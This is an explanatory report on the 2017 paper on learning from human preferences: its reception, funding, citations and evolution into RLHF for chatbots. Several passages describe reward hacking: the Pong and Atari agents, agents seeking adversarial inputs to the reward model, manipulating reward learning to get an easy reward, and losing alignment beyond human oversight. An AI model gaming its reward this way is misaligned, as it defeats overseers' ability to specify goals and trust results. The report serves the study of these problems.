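Fortune (2017) mentioned the paper in passing on 12 December, in an article about a newer DeepMind project. That project tested whether algorithms would let people switch them off, avoid harmful side effects and cope when conditions changed after training.

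### Amodei's argument for working on goals

In two interviews from July, Amodei explained the paper to people who were interested in AI risk and had more time than a news reporter. Jeff Kaufman interviewed him for a project on the risks of superintelligence because Amodei was a machine-learning researcher who worried about those risks. Kaufman published his notes on 4 July as *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017).

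In Kaufman's summary, Amodei divided intelligence into three abilities: predicting what the environment will do, acting on those predictions, and having complex goals. Researchers had mostly worked on prediction and action, which made sense because many hard problems, such as winning at Go or recognising handwriting, have simple goals. Where the goal was hard to specify, neglecting the third ability mostly just limited what people could use AI for.

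Amodei thought the neglect could become dangerous if prediction and action got too far ahead. He worried that researchers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, with little experience of specifying complex goals. They might then get the goals wrong when it mattered most. He wanted them to start practising early, and offered the paper as an example. Kaufman called it "only a step", though one of the kind Amodei thought the field needed more of.

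Kaufman also noted that the system could ask for feedback only where it was most uncertain. It was designed to do this, but the ablation study found no clear benefit from choosing queries this way, so Kaufman's description is a little more favorable than the results.

He then asked why anyone would need to work on this for altruistic reasons if companies also want their systems to do what people intend. Amodei answered that safety research is useful in the short run but more useful in the long run, so companies will tend to invest too little in it. He said there were also many more promising directions than researchers, so the topics that got attention depended heavily on what individual researchers found interesting. He added that the work would be more urgent if AGI came soon, for example if it needed only extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling.

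Amodei wanted safety work to be worth doing as machine learning even for someone who did not care about long-term risk. He thought this would keep the work grounded, because experiments would show researchers whether their ideas worked. Kaufman agreed, and noted that he had argued in 2015 that more mathematical safety research was unlikely to be productive. He was a sympathetic listener, and his notes contain no criticism of the paper.

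When OpenAI released RL-Teacher, an open-source version of the technique, it similarly described the technique as a step towards safe AI that was also useful for any RL problem whose reward is hard to specify. The release included a reward predictor that could plug into any agent, an example agent and a web page where people could give feedback.

Robert Wiblin's interview came out on 21 July on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact. According to the interview, OpenAI had about 55 staff, and its safety team was only Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to join within weeks.

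Amodei also explained to Wiblin why an Atari experiment counts as safety research. A video-game agent, a cleaning robot and an AGI can all go wrong in the same way if their designers specify the wrong objective. The mistake would do more harm in more powerful systems, but researchers could study it in weak ones, where it does less. He thought it quite possible, perhaps more than 50 per cent likely, that safety would prove manageable as AGI came closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if there is never a fire.

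Wiblin asked whether such precautions might delay useful technology. Amodei said he was not trying to slow AI down and saw his work as "broadening the scope of AI progress". He thought it might, if anything, speed progress up a little, though that was "probably a minor effect". Some safety readers would have seen even a small speed-up as a drawback.

### Praise from safety readers

The warmest assessment came in December, in an annual review of AI safety research for people deciding where to donate. Its pseudonymous writer thought the paper was perhaps his favourite of the year. The agents had performed significantly better than he would have expected, and he was glad to see OpenAI and DeepMind working together. He admitted that his liking for it was unsurprising, as Christiano and Amodei had both worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

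He was most interested in how the paper fitted into Christiano's larger plan, in which people train an AI that then trains another AI, and so on. At first he had thought the plan interesting but remote from mainstream machine learning. After noticing many practical papers on imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert, he came to see it as a promising way to bring safety into the mainstream. The 2017 paper supports only part of that view, because it covers only the first step of the plan.

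The praise carries more weight because this reviewer was wary of safety research that solves only local problems. He thought such work probably brought unsafe human-level AI closer, and said many of the year's papers were of this kind, though he declined to name them. He evidently didn't count this paper among them, but he didn't explain why or discuss whether learning from human preferences might also make AI products more useful.

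He was also fairly independent of the authors. He disclosed that he had once been a summer fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that works on the mathematics of safe AI, and that he had friends at several research institutes. He listed no ties to OpenAI or DeepMind. However, his comments on the paper take up one short paragraph in a survey of dozens of works, and he did not discuss the failures on Atari.

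Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had read a draft of the paper, and the authors thanked her in their acknowledgements. She wrote *Deep Safety*, the Future of Life Institute's report on the NIPS conference, and included the paper among four on "value alignment". She thought its method used limited human feedback very efficiently and scaled much better than earlier methods, which allowed agents to learn much more complex objectives.

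Krakovna gave the paper one paragraph and raised no objections. She was more critical of another of the four papers, which was about inferring what a designer really wants from an imperfect reward function. She found its results encouraging but doubted that they would carry over from toy environments, and worried that the agent might avoid anything new. Her favourite talks at the conference's workshop on aligned AI were Ian Goodfellow's on machine-learning security and Gillian Hadfield's on what AI researchers could learn from incomplete contracts.

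Goodfellow's argument, as Krakovna reported it, applies directly to the method of Christiano and colleagues, although she did not make the connection. He discussed adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a neural network to make a confident mistake. An advanced agent might seek out such inputs to its own reward function because they bring high reward. Making the agent account for its uncertainty would not be enough, since a network can be both confident and wrong. The 2017 method used disagreement between its three reward models to find gaps in what they had learned, which would miss a mistake that all three shared.

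Students and researchers at Cambridge discussed the paper on 15 November, in a seminar series called Engineering Safe AI. Jessica Yung presented its model and experiments. In her abstract, she gave much the same reason for the work as OpenAI's announcement had. The experiments taught only physical behaviours, but Yung could imagine the same approach "learning moral values as well".

### MIRI and other reasons for indifference

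MIRI included the paper in a list of links at the end of its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), dated 25 July, after its own news. In the copy that the Future of Life Institute (2017) posted, the entry calls the paper "A collaboration between DeepMind and OpenAI" and offers no opinion. MIRI evidently thought the paper worth sharing with its readers, and the lack of comment doesn't show that it disliked the paper, since the neighbouring entries have no comments either.

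MIRI's researchers and Christiano disagreed about research strategy, however, and had done so since before the paper. MIRI's February 2017 newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute (2017) also posted, refers to an earlier post on why they were "pursuing different research directions". MIRI was taking a mathematical approach to highly reliable agent design. The two sides were on good terms. Leike became a research advisor to MIRI that month, and MIRI held a workshop on Christiano's research agenda.

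Amodei told Wiblin that, as he understood it, some people at MIRI believed that an AGI would destroy humanity by default, or that preventing this would require solving an extremely hard mathematical problem. He did not accept either claim, but he thought such a disaster was possible and worth taking seriously.

How much the 2017 experiments mattered for safety depends partly on who was right about whether powerful systems will fail in the same ways as weak ones. If they will, teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip is useful practice for specifying goals. If powerful systems will instead raise new problems that only a better theory can solve, the experiments show only that people can communicate a goal to a weak agent. The paper's results could not settle this because all of its agents were weak.

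The most pointed criticism in 2017 came from the conference reviewers, two of whom doubted that the method was new enough. Other people may not have found the idea attractive. In January 2021, one reader remembered reacting with "Ugh" and skipping the paper, because relying on human feedback looked like a step back from systems that teach themselves. It reminded the reader of the huge amount of human labour spent labelling datasets. By then, the reader thought the paper was "a big deal" and easy to underestimate.

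## Who paid for the work, and did it attract money?

OpenAI and DeepMind paid for the 2017 paper out of their own budgets. OpenAI was funded by donations at the time, and DeepMind belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company. OpenAI had secured a $30 million grant three months before the paper came out, but the funder did not mention this research among its reasons. Outside funders later paid for some related projects, but the sums were small compared with the laboratories' spending.

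### The laboratories' budgets

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had to file public tax returns. *Openai Inc*, a page by the news organisation ProPublica, which collects these returns, shows that the laboratory took in $33.2 million in 2017, all but $110 of it from contributions. Cause IQ, which compiles data on nonprofits, lists $16.0 million from YC Org, a nonprofit connected with the start-up investor Y Combinator, in the tax period ending that December, nearly half of the year's contributions.

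OpenAI spent $28.7 million in 2017, about two and a half times as much as in 2016. Roughly half went on salaries. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, according to EncycloReader, which is a copy of Wikipedia and so a weak source.

The returns do not show how much of this went on safety. OpenAI reported its entire programme spending for 2017, $28.5 million, as a single item on its *Form 990*. The experiments cost far less than the researchers' time. At the paper's estimate of about $61 per Atari run, a hundred runs would have cost about $6,100. OpenAI had about 55 staff in July 2017, which gives an average salary of roughly $266,000. If the paper's three OpenAI authors had each spent half a year on it, their pay would have come to about $400,000, or 1.4 per cent of the laboratory's spending that year.

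Business Insider reported from DeepMind's British company accounts that it spent £333.8 million ($433 million) in 2017, about 15 times as much as OpenAI, including £200 million on staff. DeepMind had revenue of £54.4 million, which it explained in its next accounts came from technical services to other companies in the same group. Alphabet was therefore both DeepMind's owner and its source of revenue, and DeepMind still lost £302 million that year. It did not depend on grants or donations, and its research papers did not have to attract money.

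### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017), a funder whose priorities included the risks of advanced AI, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI did not have to spend it on safety. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member.

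Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It also reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups working only on reducing risk. It was willing to spend a lot of money on a small chance of a very large effect.

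OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the broader grant instead. It explained that working closely with OpenAI was much more likely to achieve its goals than "supporting any particular line of research" at that point. It never mentioned learning from human preferences, but Karnofsky expected to encourage alignment research at OpenAI, "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", and the 2017 paper is the kind of work he could have had in mind.

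He was also well placed to know about it. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were both its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also said it relied largely on its technical advisers when it chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates. It did not say which advisers, but Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI, so its high opinion of the laboratory was not fully independent.

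Open Philanthropy's grant came too early to be a response to the paper, and probably too late to have started the research. Christiano had set out the larger plan in his January slides, and the NIPS deadline came only about two months after the grant. At most, the grant helped pay for the last part of the work.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, criticized the grant, objecting to the partnership and not to any research. He wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI mainly gained the approval of a funder known for its concern about safety, and he called the donation "nominal". The tax data do not support that word, because $10 million a year was more than a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017 and almost nine-tenths of what it spent in 2016. He may still be right about the approval, since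 a large donation can also serve as an endorsement.

### Grants after the paper

A piece of safety research could attract money in 2017. That year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because one of its reviewers was impressed by MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. That work was abstract, whereas "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on Atari games and simulated robots.

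The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, was the most likely source of similar money for work on human preferences. Krakovna, one of its founders, praised the paper in a conference report that the institute published, and in the same report she pointed readers to its new grant programme. The results came out the following July. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, listed ten grants of between $78,289 and $276,000, all funded by Elon Musk.

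Three of the grants, worth $675,000 in all, went to projects close to the 2017 paper. Readers can judge how close from the project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*.

- Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford received $250,000. Her project would learn people's reward functions "by eliciting comparisons from a mixed set of humans". This is the nearest match in method. Her particular interest was in people who want different things, such as passengers who prefer a more or less cautious self-driving car, whereas the 2017 paper fitted one reward function to everyone's answers.
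- Peter Stone of the University of Texas received $200,000 to teach agents moral behaviour through negative feedback from human teammates. His method was a new version of TAMER, so the project grew out of his own earlier work.
- Owain Evans of Oxford received $225,000 to study Christiano's larger plan. Because no AI was good enough to test the plan directly, people would stand in for the AI and try to solve hard problems by splitting them into small, mostly independent parts.

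None of the three summaries refers to the 2017 paper. Comparisons were already an established method, so Sadigh's choice does not show that the paper influenced her.

Evans's project has the clearest link to Christiano, but its summary also gives a reason not to rely on the paper's method alone. According to the summary, existing approaches, including RL, may not be safe to scale up, because an agent can stop being aligned once it has greater cognitive resources than the human overseeing it. The judges in the 2017 experiments could easily tell whether a robot had done a backflip, but the Future of Life Institute was paying for research on what to do when people can no longer judge the behaviour so easily.

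Open Philanthropy also supported this part of Christiano's programme. It had given a grant to Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit that ran experiments on splitting up questions in this way, and by the end of 2018 Ought had applied to renew it. The money went to steps of Christiano's plan beyond the 2017 paper.

The Future of Life Institute had offered its grants to researchers at universities and other nonprofit institutions, so DeepMind was ineligible. OpenAI was still a nonprofit, but the whole $2 million would have covered only about two weeks of its spending in 2018. These examples leave out public research agencies and most of Open Philanthropy's other grants, so the paper may still have led someone to fund work on human preferences.

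### Why an admirer gave his money elsewhere

The pseudonymous reviewer who had praised the paper in his guide for donors gave significant sums to MIRI and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that studies threats to humanity, including AI. He gave a much smaller sum to AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive. He published his choices in a simple cipher so readers could make up their own minds first.

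He wanted to compare what organisations produced with what they spent, and he discussed the 2017 paper separately, as related work by others. He was impressed by how much GCRI had published that year after spending only about $117,000. He thought MIRI's mathematical work was unlikely to succeed but "basically irreplaceable", because hardly anyone else would do it.

A year later, the reviewer said that OpenAI and DeepMind had both done good work, but that relatively small donors could not meaningfully support it. OpenAI was well funded and its safety team was part of a larger organisation, and DeepMind was part of Google.

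This is reasonable because a gift of $10,000 would have covered 8.5 per cent of GCRI's spending in 2017, but only 0.035 per cent of OpenAI's. The donor also could not have counted on the money going to safety. Amodei and Christiano were two of about 55 staff, so if OpenAI had spread the gift evenly, roughly $360 of it would have supported their team. A larger gift would have been no more certain to go to safety unless the donor could attach conditions to it. DeepMind was even harder to support, because it was a company with a rich owner and no obvious use for a donation.

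In 2018 the reviewer stopped giving to MIRI, which had decided to keep most of its research private. He gave to GCRI again and, for the first time, to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which studied how machines could learn human values by other methods. Giving to the Center was probably the closest a small donor could come to paying for the kind of work the 2017 paper described. He suggested that people who wanted to help OpenAI or DeepMind apply for jobs there.

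### Money inside the laboratories

Both laboratories grew quickly during these years. The table gives OpenAI's figures from ProPublica's tax data, and salaries include executive pay. Business Insider reported DeepMind's figures for 2016 and 2017, and Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019) reported the figure for 2018.

| Year | OpenAI, total spending | OpenAI, salaries | DeepMind, staff costs |
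|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11.2 million | $6.7 million | £104.7 million |
| 2017 | $28.7 million | $14.6 million | £200 million |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | $13.2 million | £398 million |

This growth can't be credited to the paper. DeepMind's staff costs nearly doubled in 2017, when the paper was out for only half the year, and nearly doubled again in 2018, so their growth did not speed up after it appeared. OpenAI's salaries did not rise in 2018, so the extra spending went on other things, and computing was probably a large part of it. The machine in the 2017 paper's cost estimate had 16 processors, while OpenAI, according to EncycloReader, rented 128,000 for several weeks in the summer of 2018 to train software to play the video game Dota 2.

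OpenAI's contributions rose from $33.2 million in 2017 to $49.9 million in 2018, but $20 million of the later figure was a 2017 pledge that arrived late, according to *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 return. If the pledge is counted in 2017, contributions fell from $53.2 million to $29.9 million. OpenAI did not name the donor or give the month of the pledge, so it could have come before or after the paper.

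In early 2018, OpenAI announced that it was looking for a broader group of funders and said it needed to invest more in people and computing to make "consequential breakthroughs". It gave robotics and Dota as examples of its applied work.

The laboratories did keep paying for research on human feedback. In 2018 DeepMind published a follow-up on Atari that combined human preferences with demonstrations, and the longer research plan by Leike and colleagues. It also hired Tom Everitt, who had studied what happens when an agent's reward signal is faulty. At OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei worked with Geoffrey Irving on a proposal for training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. None of this required an outside grant, so it would not appear in grant records.

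The salaries could be larger than the grants. OpenAI paid Amodei $384,167 in 2018, while the Future of Life Institute's largest grants that year were $276,000 each, for projects that could last up to three years. Amodei was a research director by then and had duties beyond safety, so only part of his salary paid for work like the 2017 paper. OpenAI's tax data do not show how much.

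## How was it cited, and by whom?

Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" 15th among the most influential papers from NIPS 2017, or roughly in the top 2 per cent of the 679 accepted papers. The ranking is based on citations in research papers and granted patents. The certificate doesn't give the number of citations or their dates, so it is unclear how many came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when many more authors had a reason to mention the paper.

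The evidence from before then comes from scattered dates rather than a yearly count. It includes two surveys from 2018, follow-up work from 2018 to 2021, a bibliography from late 2020 and a map of AI safety research from early 2022. Researchers used and discussed the paper from the start, but mostly treated its method as one of several ways to tell an agent what people want.

### Two surveys from 2018

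Less than a year after the paper appeared, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) discussed it as a partial answer to reward hacking. The review covered Christiano and colleagues' use of human comparisons after inverse RL and cooperative inverse RL, in which the agent learns a person's preferences while both act in the same environment.

Everitt and colleagues illustrated the method with an agent near a cliff. If people consistently prefer clips in which the agent does not fall off, the reward model will learn to give falling a low reward. They also mentioned a related approach by Warnell and colleagues (2017), which needed only 15 minutes of human feedback to teach an agent the Atari game Bowling. The judges in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" spent about five hours per game, but Bowling was not one of their seven games, so the figures are not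 directly comparable.

Everitt and colleagues argued that learning from actions and learning from comparisons are not very different, because choosing one action over another amounts to preferring the future it leads to. But an agent can only learn from a person's actions if it assumes the person acts somewhat rationally, and people have systematic biases. Comparisons seem to need a weaker assumption, since it may be easier to state a preference correctly than to act on it. However, comparisons in the 2017 method always concern past events, whereas an agent in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) usually learns from a person's action which future events the person wants.

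In the cliff example, the judges can mark down a fall only after seeing one. This limitation is harmless in a simulator but not with an expensive robot. Everitt and colleagues cited an estimate that a standard deep RL agent makes about a million catastrophic mistakes during training.

They also saw a trade-off in learning a reward function during training. Data collected beforehand may not cover situations the agent reaches later, which caused the failure in the Pong ablation. But an advanced agent that is still learning its reward function might try to influence the data so that it learns a reward that is easy to obtain. The Pong agent was far too simple to do this deliberately.

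In December 2018, Carroll's *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* grouped the paper with inverse RL and inverse reward design, in which the agent treats a human-written reward function only as a clue to what the person wants. Carroll put Christiano's larger plan in a separate category, with methods based on imitation. Readers of the survey would have seen the paper and the plan as rival proposals, although Christiano had described learning from feedback as one option for the plan's first step.

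Carroll was more sceptical than Everitt and colleagues. The method assumes that people are "Boltzmann rational", the same assumption that underlies the Bradley–Terry formula. Carroll pointed out that clips must also be long enough to show progress towards long-term goals and clear enough to understand. It was therefore uncertain whether the method could handle complex tasks with subtle differences between clips and rewards that arrive much later. The trouble with Qbert supports this doubt, since the authors suspected that short clips had confused the judges.

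Carroll called the amount of human interaction the main bottleneck and thought it unclear whether attempts to reduce it would work in complex settings. He also said the software chose the most informative clips, but the ablation study did not support this.

### Reproducing the method and reducing the labels

Matthew Rahtz built his own version instead of using OpenAI's RL-Teacher, and described the experience in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). Getting it to work took him about eight months instead of the expected three, and he spent about $850 on computing. The 2017 paper's estimate of $25 in computing per Atari run did not include the failed runs a newcomer would need. His account is evidence against Reviewer 2's view that the extension was trivial.

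The most direct follow-up came from the same two laboratories. In their 2018 conference paper *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained a reward model on both expert demonstrations and comparisons of clips. Three of the six authors had worked on the 2017 paper. In seven of the nine Atari games they tested, their DQN-based agent beat a baseline that only imitated the demonstrations, and in two of the nine it was strictly superhuman.

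Demonstrations address a weakness of the original method. An agent that starts by acting at random may never reach the interesting parts of a game, so the people judging it have no good behavior to choose. A demonstration shows it those parts from the start, and the comparisons can then help it do better than the demonstrator. Carroll noted that methods based on imitation alone need extra assumptions to exceed human performance.

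Ibarz and colleagues also examined how well the learned reward matched the true one, which Reviewer 1 had asked about in 2017. They reported some cases of reward hacking, so adding demonstrations did not eliminate the problem Christiano and colleagues had seen in Pong.

Leike kept working on reward learning, according to the titles listed in ML Anthology's *Leike, Jan*. Two of his papers from 2020 address the concerns Everitt and colleagues had raised. In one, he, Siddharth Reddy and others asked people to judge hypothetical behaviour, so that an agent could learn about dangerous situations without entering them. In the other, he, Stuart Armstrong and others studied the pitfalls of learning a reward function while acting on it, including an agent manipulating the learning process. In 2022, Rahtz and others published work on using human feedback for safe RL in 3D environments, the kind of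 setting Leike had proposed to The Verge as the next test.

Other researchers focused on the number of labels. In January 2021, the reader who had once skipped the paper thought that a thousand or so judgements per task still sounded like a lot, and proposed giving agents some prior knowledge of the world before training, combining comparisons with demonstrations, and eventually letting people give feedback in conversation.

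Later that year, Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published PEBBLE, which kept the 2017 paper's basic design of a reward model trained on pairs of clips. Its agent was pre-trained by exploring without any reward from people, so the first clips that judges saw already contained varied behaviour. PEBBLE also stored the agent's past experience and relabelled it whenever the reward model changed, whereas the 2017 robot agents learned only from recent experience because TRPO discards old data. On simulated robot tasks, PEBBLE needed substantially fewer comparisons than the 2017 method.

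### Who was reading it before 2022?

The conference filed Christiano and colleagues' poster under preference learning, game playing, control, reinforcement learning and robotics, but not safety or language. The preprint server also lists the paper under human–computer interaction, though this indicates only who might have found it relevant, not who cited it.

Robotics researchers already had their own work on learning from comparisons. *Preference-based learning*, a reading list for a Berkeley course in autumn 2021, includes the 2017 paper alongside Wirth's 2016 method, PEBBLE and several papers on choosing informative questions for people. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published one of these at a robotics conference the same year as the 2017 paper. Students would have met the work of Christiano and colleagues as a contribution to an established subject.

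Safety researchers cited the paper for a different purpose, as preliminary evidence on how much data it takes to learn a reward model from human feedback. *Measuring and forecasting risks*, an undated call for research on measuring the risks of machine learning, argues that human values are too complex to code by hand and that systems will probably need such models. It cites the 2017 paper next to a 2020 paper by Nisan Stiennon and others on training language models to write summaries, which suggests that at least some safety researchers saw the two as parts of the same line of work.

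In late 2020, Riedel and Deibel published the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of research on the safety of transformative AI with citation counts from Google Scholar. They aimed for nearly complete coverage of formal papers from organisations with a significant safety focus, including OpenAI and DeepMind, and had about 360 such items for 2016 to 2020. Their software did not record when each citation was made, so the database could not show how interest in a paper had changed over time.

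Riedel and Deibel warned that measuring research by citations had "massive" drawbacks. They wrote that a count measures how much people discuss a paper, and that the most discussed topics on Twitter are not the most important ones either. In the comments below the post, Riedel added that to judge whether a paper was notable in this field, he would need to know how often other safety papers cited it. A total for the 2017 paper would not show that, because it would combine citations from robotics, Atari research and safety.

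### A comparison with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Toner and Acharya (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tried to separate these groups of readers in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They used a map that groups papers by their citations to one another. They drew their categories from three documents, including the survey by Everitt and colleagues, and then searched for groups of papers that used terms such as "reward learning" and "human feedback".

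Toner and Acharya found three groups of papers with a substantial amount of work on reward learning, 4,039 papers in all. All three groups belonged to the wider study of how people and robots interact. The three most cited works were a 2009 review of how robots learn from demonstrations and two papers on inverse RL, from 2000 and 2004. Toner and Acharya thought reward learning fitted awkwardly into AI safety, because much of the research seemed to have other aims, such as making robots respond better to individual users.

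The 2017 paper was not in the top three. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did much better in a separate group of 1,268 works on AI risk and the future of AI, where it was the second most cited, behind Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near* and ahead of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

This does not show that the earlier paper had more citations. The top works on reward learning had been available to cite for 8 to 17 years longer than the 2017 paper, and the two papers may have been ranked in very different kinds of groups. Toner and Acharya also warned that reward-learning research using deep RL might be placed in a group mainly about ordinary deep RL, which they would not have counted as safety research. The 2017 paper could easily have been placed there. Still, *Concrete Problems* had clearly become a standard reference in writing on AI risk by 2022, and the map contains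 no similar evidence for the 2017 paper, which followed from it.

### Was recognition delayed?

Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts little notice for years and then a great deal. Qing Ke, Emilio Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, proposed a measure called the beauty coefficient. It compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line from its first year to its peak year. If $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$ after publication and $t_m$ is the peak year, the height of the line in year $t$ is

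$$\ell_t = c_0 + \frac{c_{t_m} - c_0}{t_m}\,t$$

and the coefficient is

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}$$

Dividing by $c_t$ gives more weight to shortfalls in years when the paper got few citations. Suppose a paper gets 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 citations in its first five years. Its citations lie on the line, so $B$ is 0. If it instead gets 2 citations a year for four years and then 10, it falls short of the line by 2, 4 and 6 in the middle three years. Dividing each shortfall by 2 and adding the results gives a $B$ of 6.

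Computing $B$ for the 2017 paper requires its citations for each year, which neither Riedel and Deibel's method nor Paper Digest's ranking provides. The result would need careful interpretation, because a paper whose citations double every year, from 10 to 160 over five years, has a $B$ of about 3 even though it was never neglected. The peak also sets the slope of the line, so a surge after ChatGPT would make the 2017 paper look more neglected in its early years than it seemed at the time. Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, so $B$ is most useful for comparing papers of the same age and field.

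Other evidence suggests that the paper attracted interest early. Within 18 months of publication, two surveys had discussed it, Rahtz had reproduced it and the original laboratories had published an extension. More follow-ups appeared in 2020 and 2021, before most people had heard of RLHF. If recognition came late, it was outside RL, robotics and AI safety, among readers who had little reason to follow research on agents playing Atari games.

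Christiano and colleagues posted a new version of the paper on 17 February 2023, eleven weeks after the release of ChatGPT and more than five years after the previous version.

Citations from this later period are harder to interpret. Someone writing about chatbots may cite the paper in an opening sentence as the source of RLHF without using its algorithm or discussing its experiments. This is normal in science, but it means that a rising count partly reflects the popularity of chatbots. Lee and colleagues had to engage with the 2017 method in detail to improve on it, but a citation database counts their reference the same as a passing mention.

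## How did a method for games come to train chatbots?

OpenAI researchers took about five years to turn the 2017 method into the one behind ChatGPT. They described the work in three main papers, published in 2019, 2020 and 2022. Christiano co-wrote all three, and Amodei co-wrote the first two. Christiano had hoped to get the method working on language within about a year, but the language models of 2017 were too weak.

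### A failed prototype and a late start

Evidence about the early plans comes mainly from an account Christiano wrote in 2023, after ChatGPT had made RLHF famous. It is a recollection, written to defend the work against critics who thought it had done more harm than good. Its dates mostly match the published papers.

Christiano recalled that he had first considered using only synthetic feedback in the 2017 project, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that using real people from the start would be more compelling. After the paper, Christiano planned to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of his larger plan, which he called amplification, by the end of that year. He wrote that both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. The paper on language models came out in September 2019, 27 months after the 2017 paper, so his figure is about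 right if he was counting from the middle of 2017.

Christiano made a first attempt in mid-2017 with Alec Radford, who worked on language models at OpenAI. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), then a standard design for processing text. An LSTM reads one word at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory, so it tends to lose details from far back. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano gave no figures, so it is unclear whether the language model, the reward model or the amount of feedback was the main problem.

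Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. According to Christiano, Irving wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate between AI systems, and he was more convinced than Christiano that language was the most important place to study both. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to train language models on human feedback. The team had to build much of its own software for large language models while colleagues were still developing GPT-2, the model the team would use.

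### What had to come from outside

The most important missing part was the transformer, a type of neural network that can use any earlier word in a passage directly instead of relying on a running memory. On 12 June 2017, Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, posted the paper that introduced it. Christiano and colleagues posted theirs the same day. Christiano wrote that the LSTM prototype came before the release of transformers. He may have meant that it came before OpenAI had a transformer language model, because little of "mid-2017" falls before 12 June.

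In August 2023, Amodei compared LSTMs with transformers in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said LSTMs would improve at a different rate as they grew, and that some things are very hard to represent without the transformer's ability to attend far into the past. He thought LSTMs might still succeed.

The other missing part was large-scale pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text before anyone trains it for a particular task. In 2018 Radford and others at OpenAI did this with a transformer, now known as GPT-1, and found that a little further training adapted it to many tasks. Amodei told Patel that this result convinced him about language, because a good language model was "sort of halfway to everywhere".

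Pretraining reduces what human feedback has to teach. The 2017 agents and reward models began with no knowledge of the games. A pretrained language model can already write grammatical sentences in many styles, so people only have to show it which kinds of writing they want. The reward model can also start as a copy of the language model, so it has the same knowledge of language before training on any comparisons.

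### 2019: models that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book in either a happy or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts and news articles. Ziegler and Stiennon's co-authors included Irving, Radford and three of the 2017 paper's six authors, Christiano, Amodei and Brown.

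Workers for the data company Scale AI read each passage and picked the best of four continuations or summaries. Four options made better use of their time than two, because they had to read the passage only once. The formula for their choices is the 2017 formula with more terms. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward for text $y$ in response to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that a person picks option $b$ is

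$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

If one option has a reward of 2 and the other three have 1 each, a person will pick the first with a probability of about 48 per cent.

The researchers also added a penalty for drifting away from the original language model, an idea they took from Natasha Jaques and colleagues. Write $\rho$ for the original model, $\pi$ for the model in training, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The system then trains on

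$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose training has made a summary 100 times more probable than it was under the original model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, the penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 100$, or about 0.46. They had scaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so the summary's reward has to be nearly half a standard deviation higher to offset the penalty. Without the penalty, a model they trained to score well on an automatic measure of cheerful writing produced strings of happy words with no grammar.

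For the style tasks, the model was trained on 5,000 human choices, about as many as one Atari game took in 2017. Labellers preferred its text to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for happiness and 86 per cent for description. Training on up to 20,000 choices brought no further gain. The model also beat one trained on an automatic measure of positive writing in 77 per cent of comparisons, so people had taught it something that the automatic measure did not capture.

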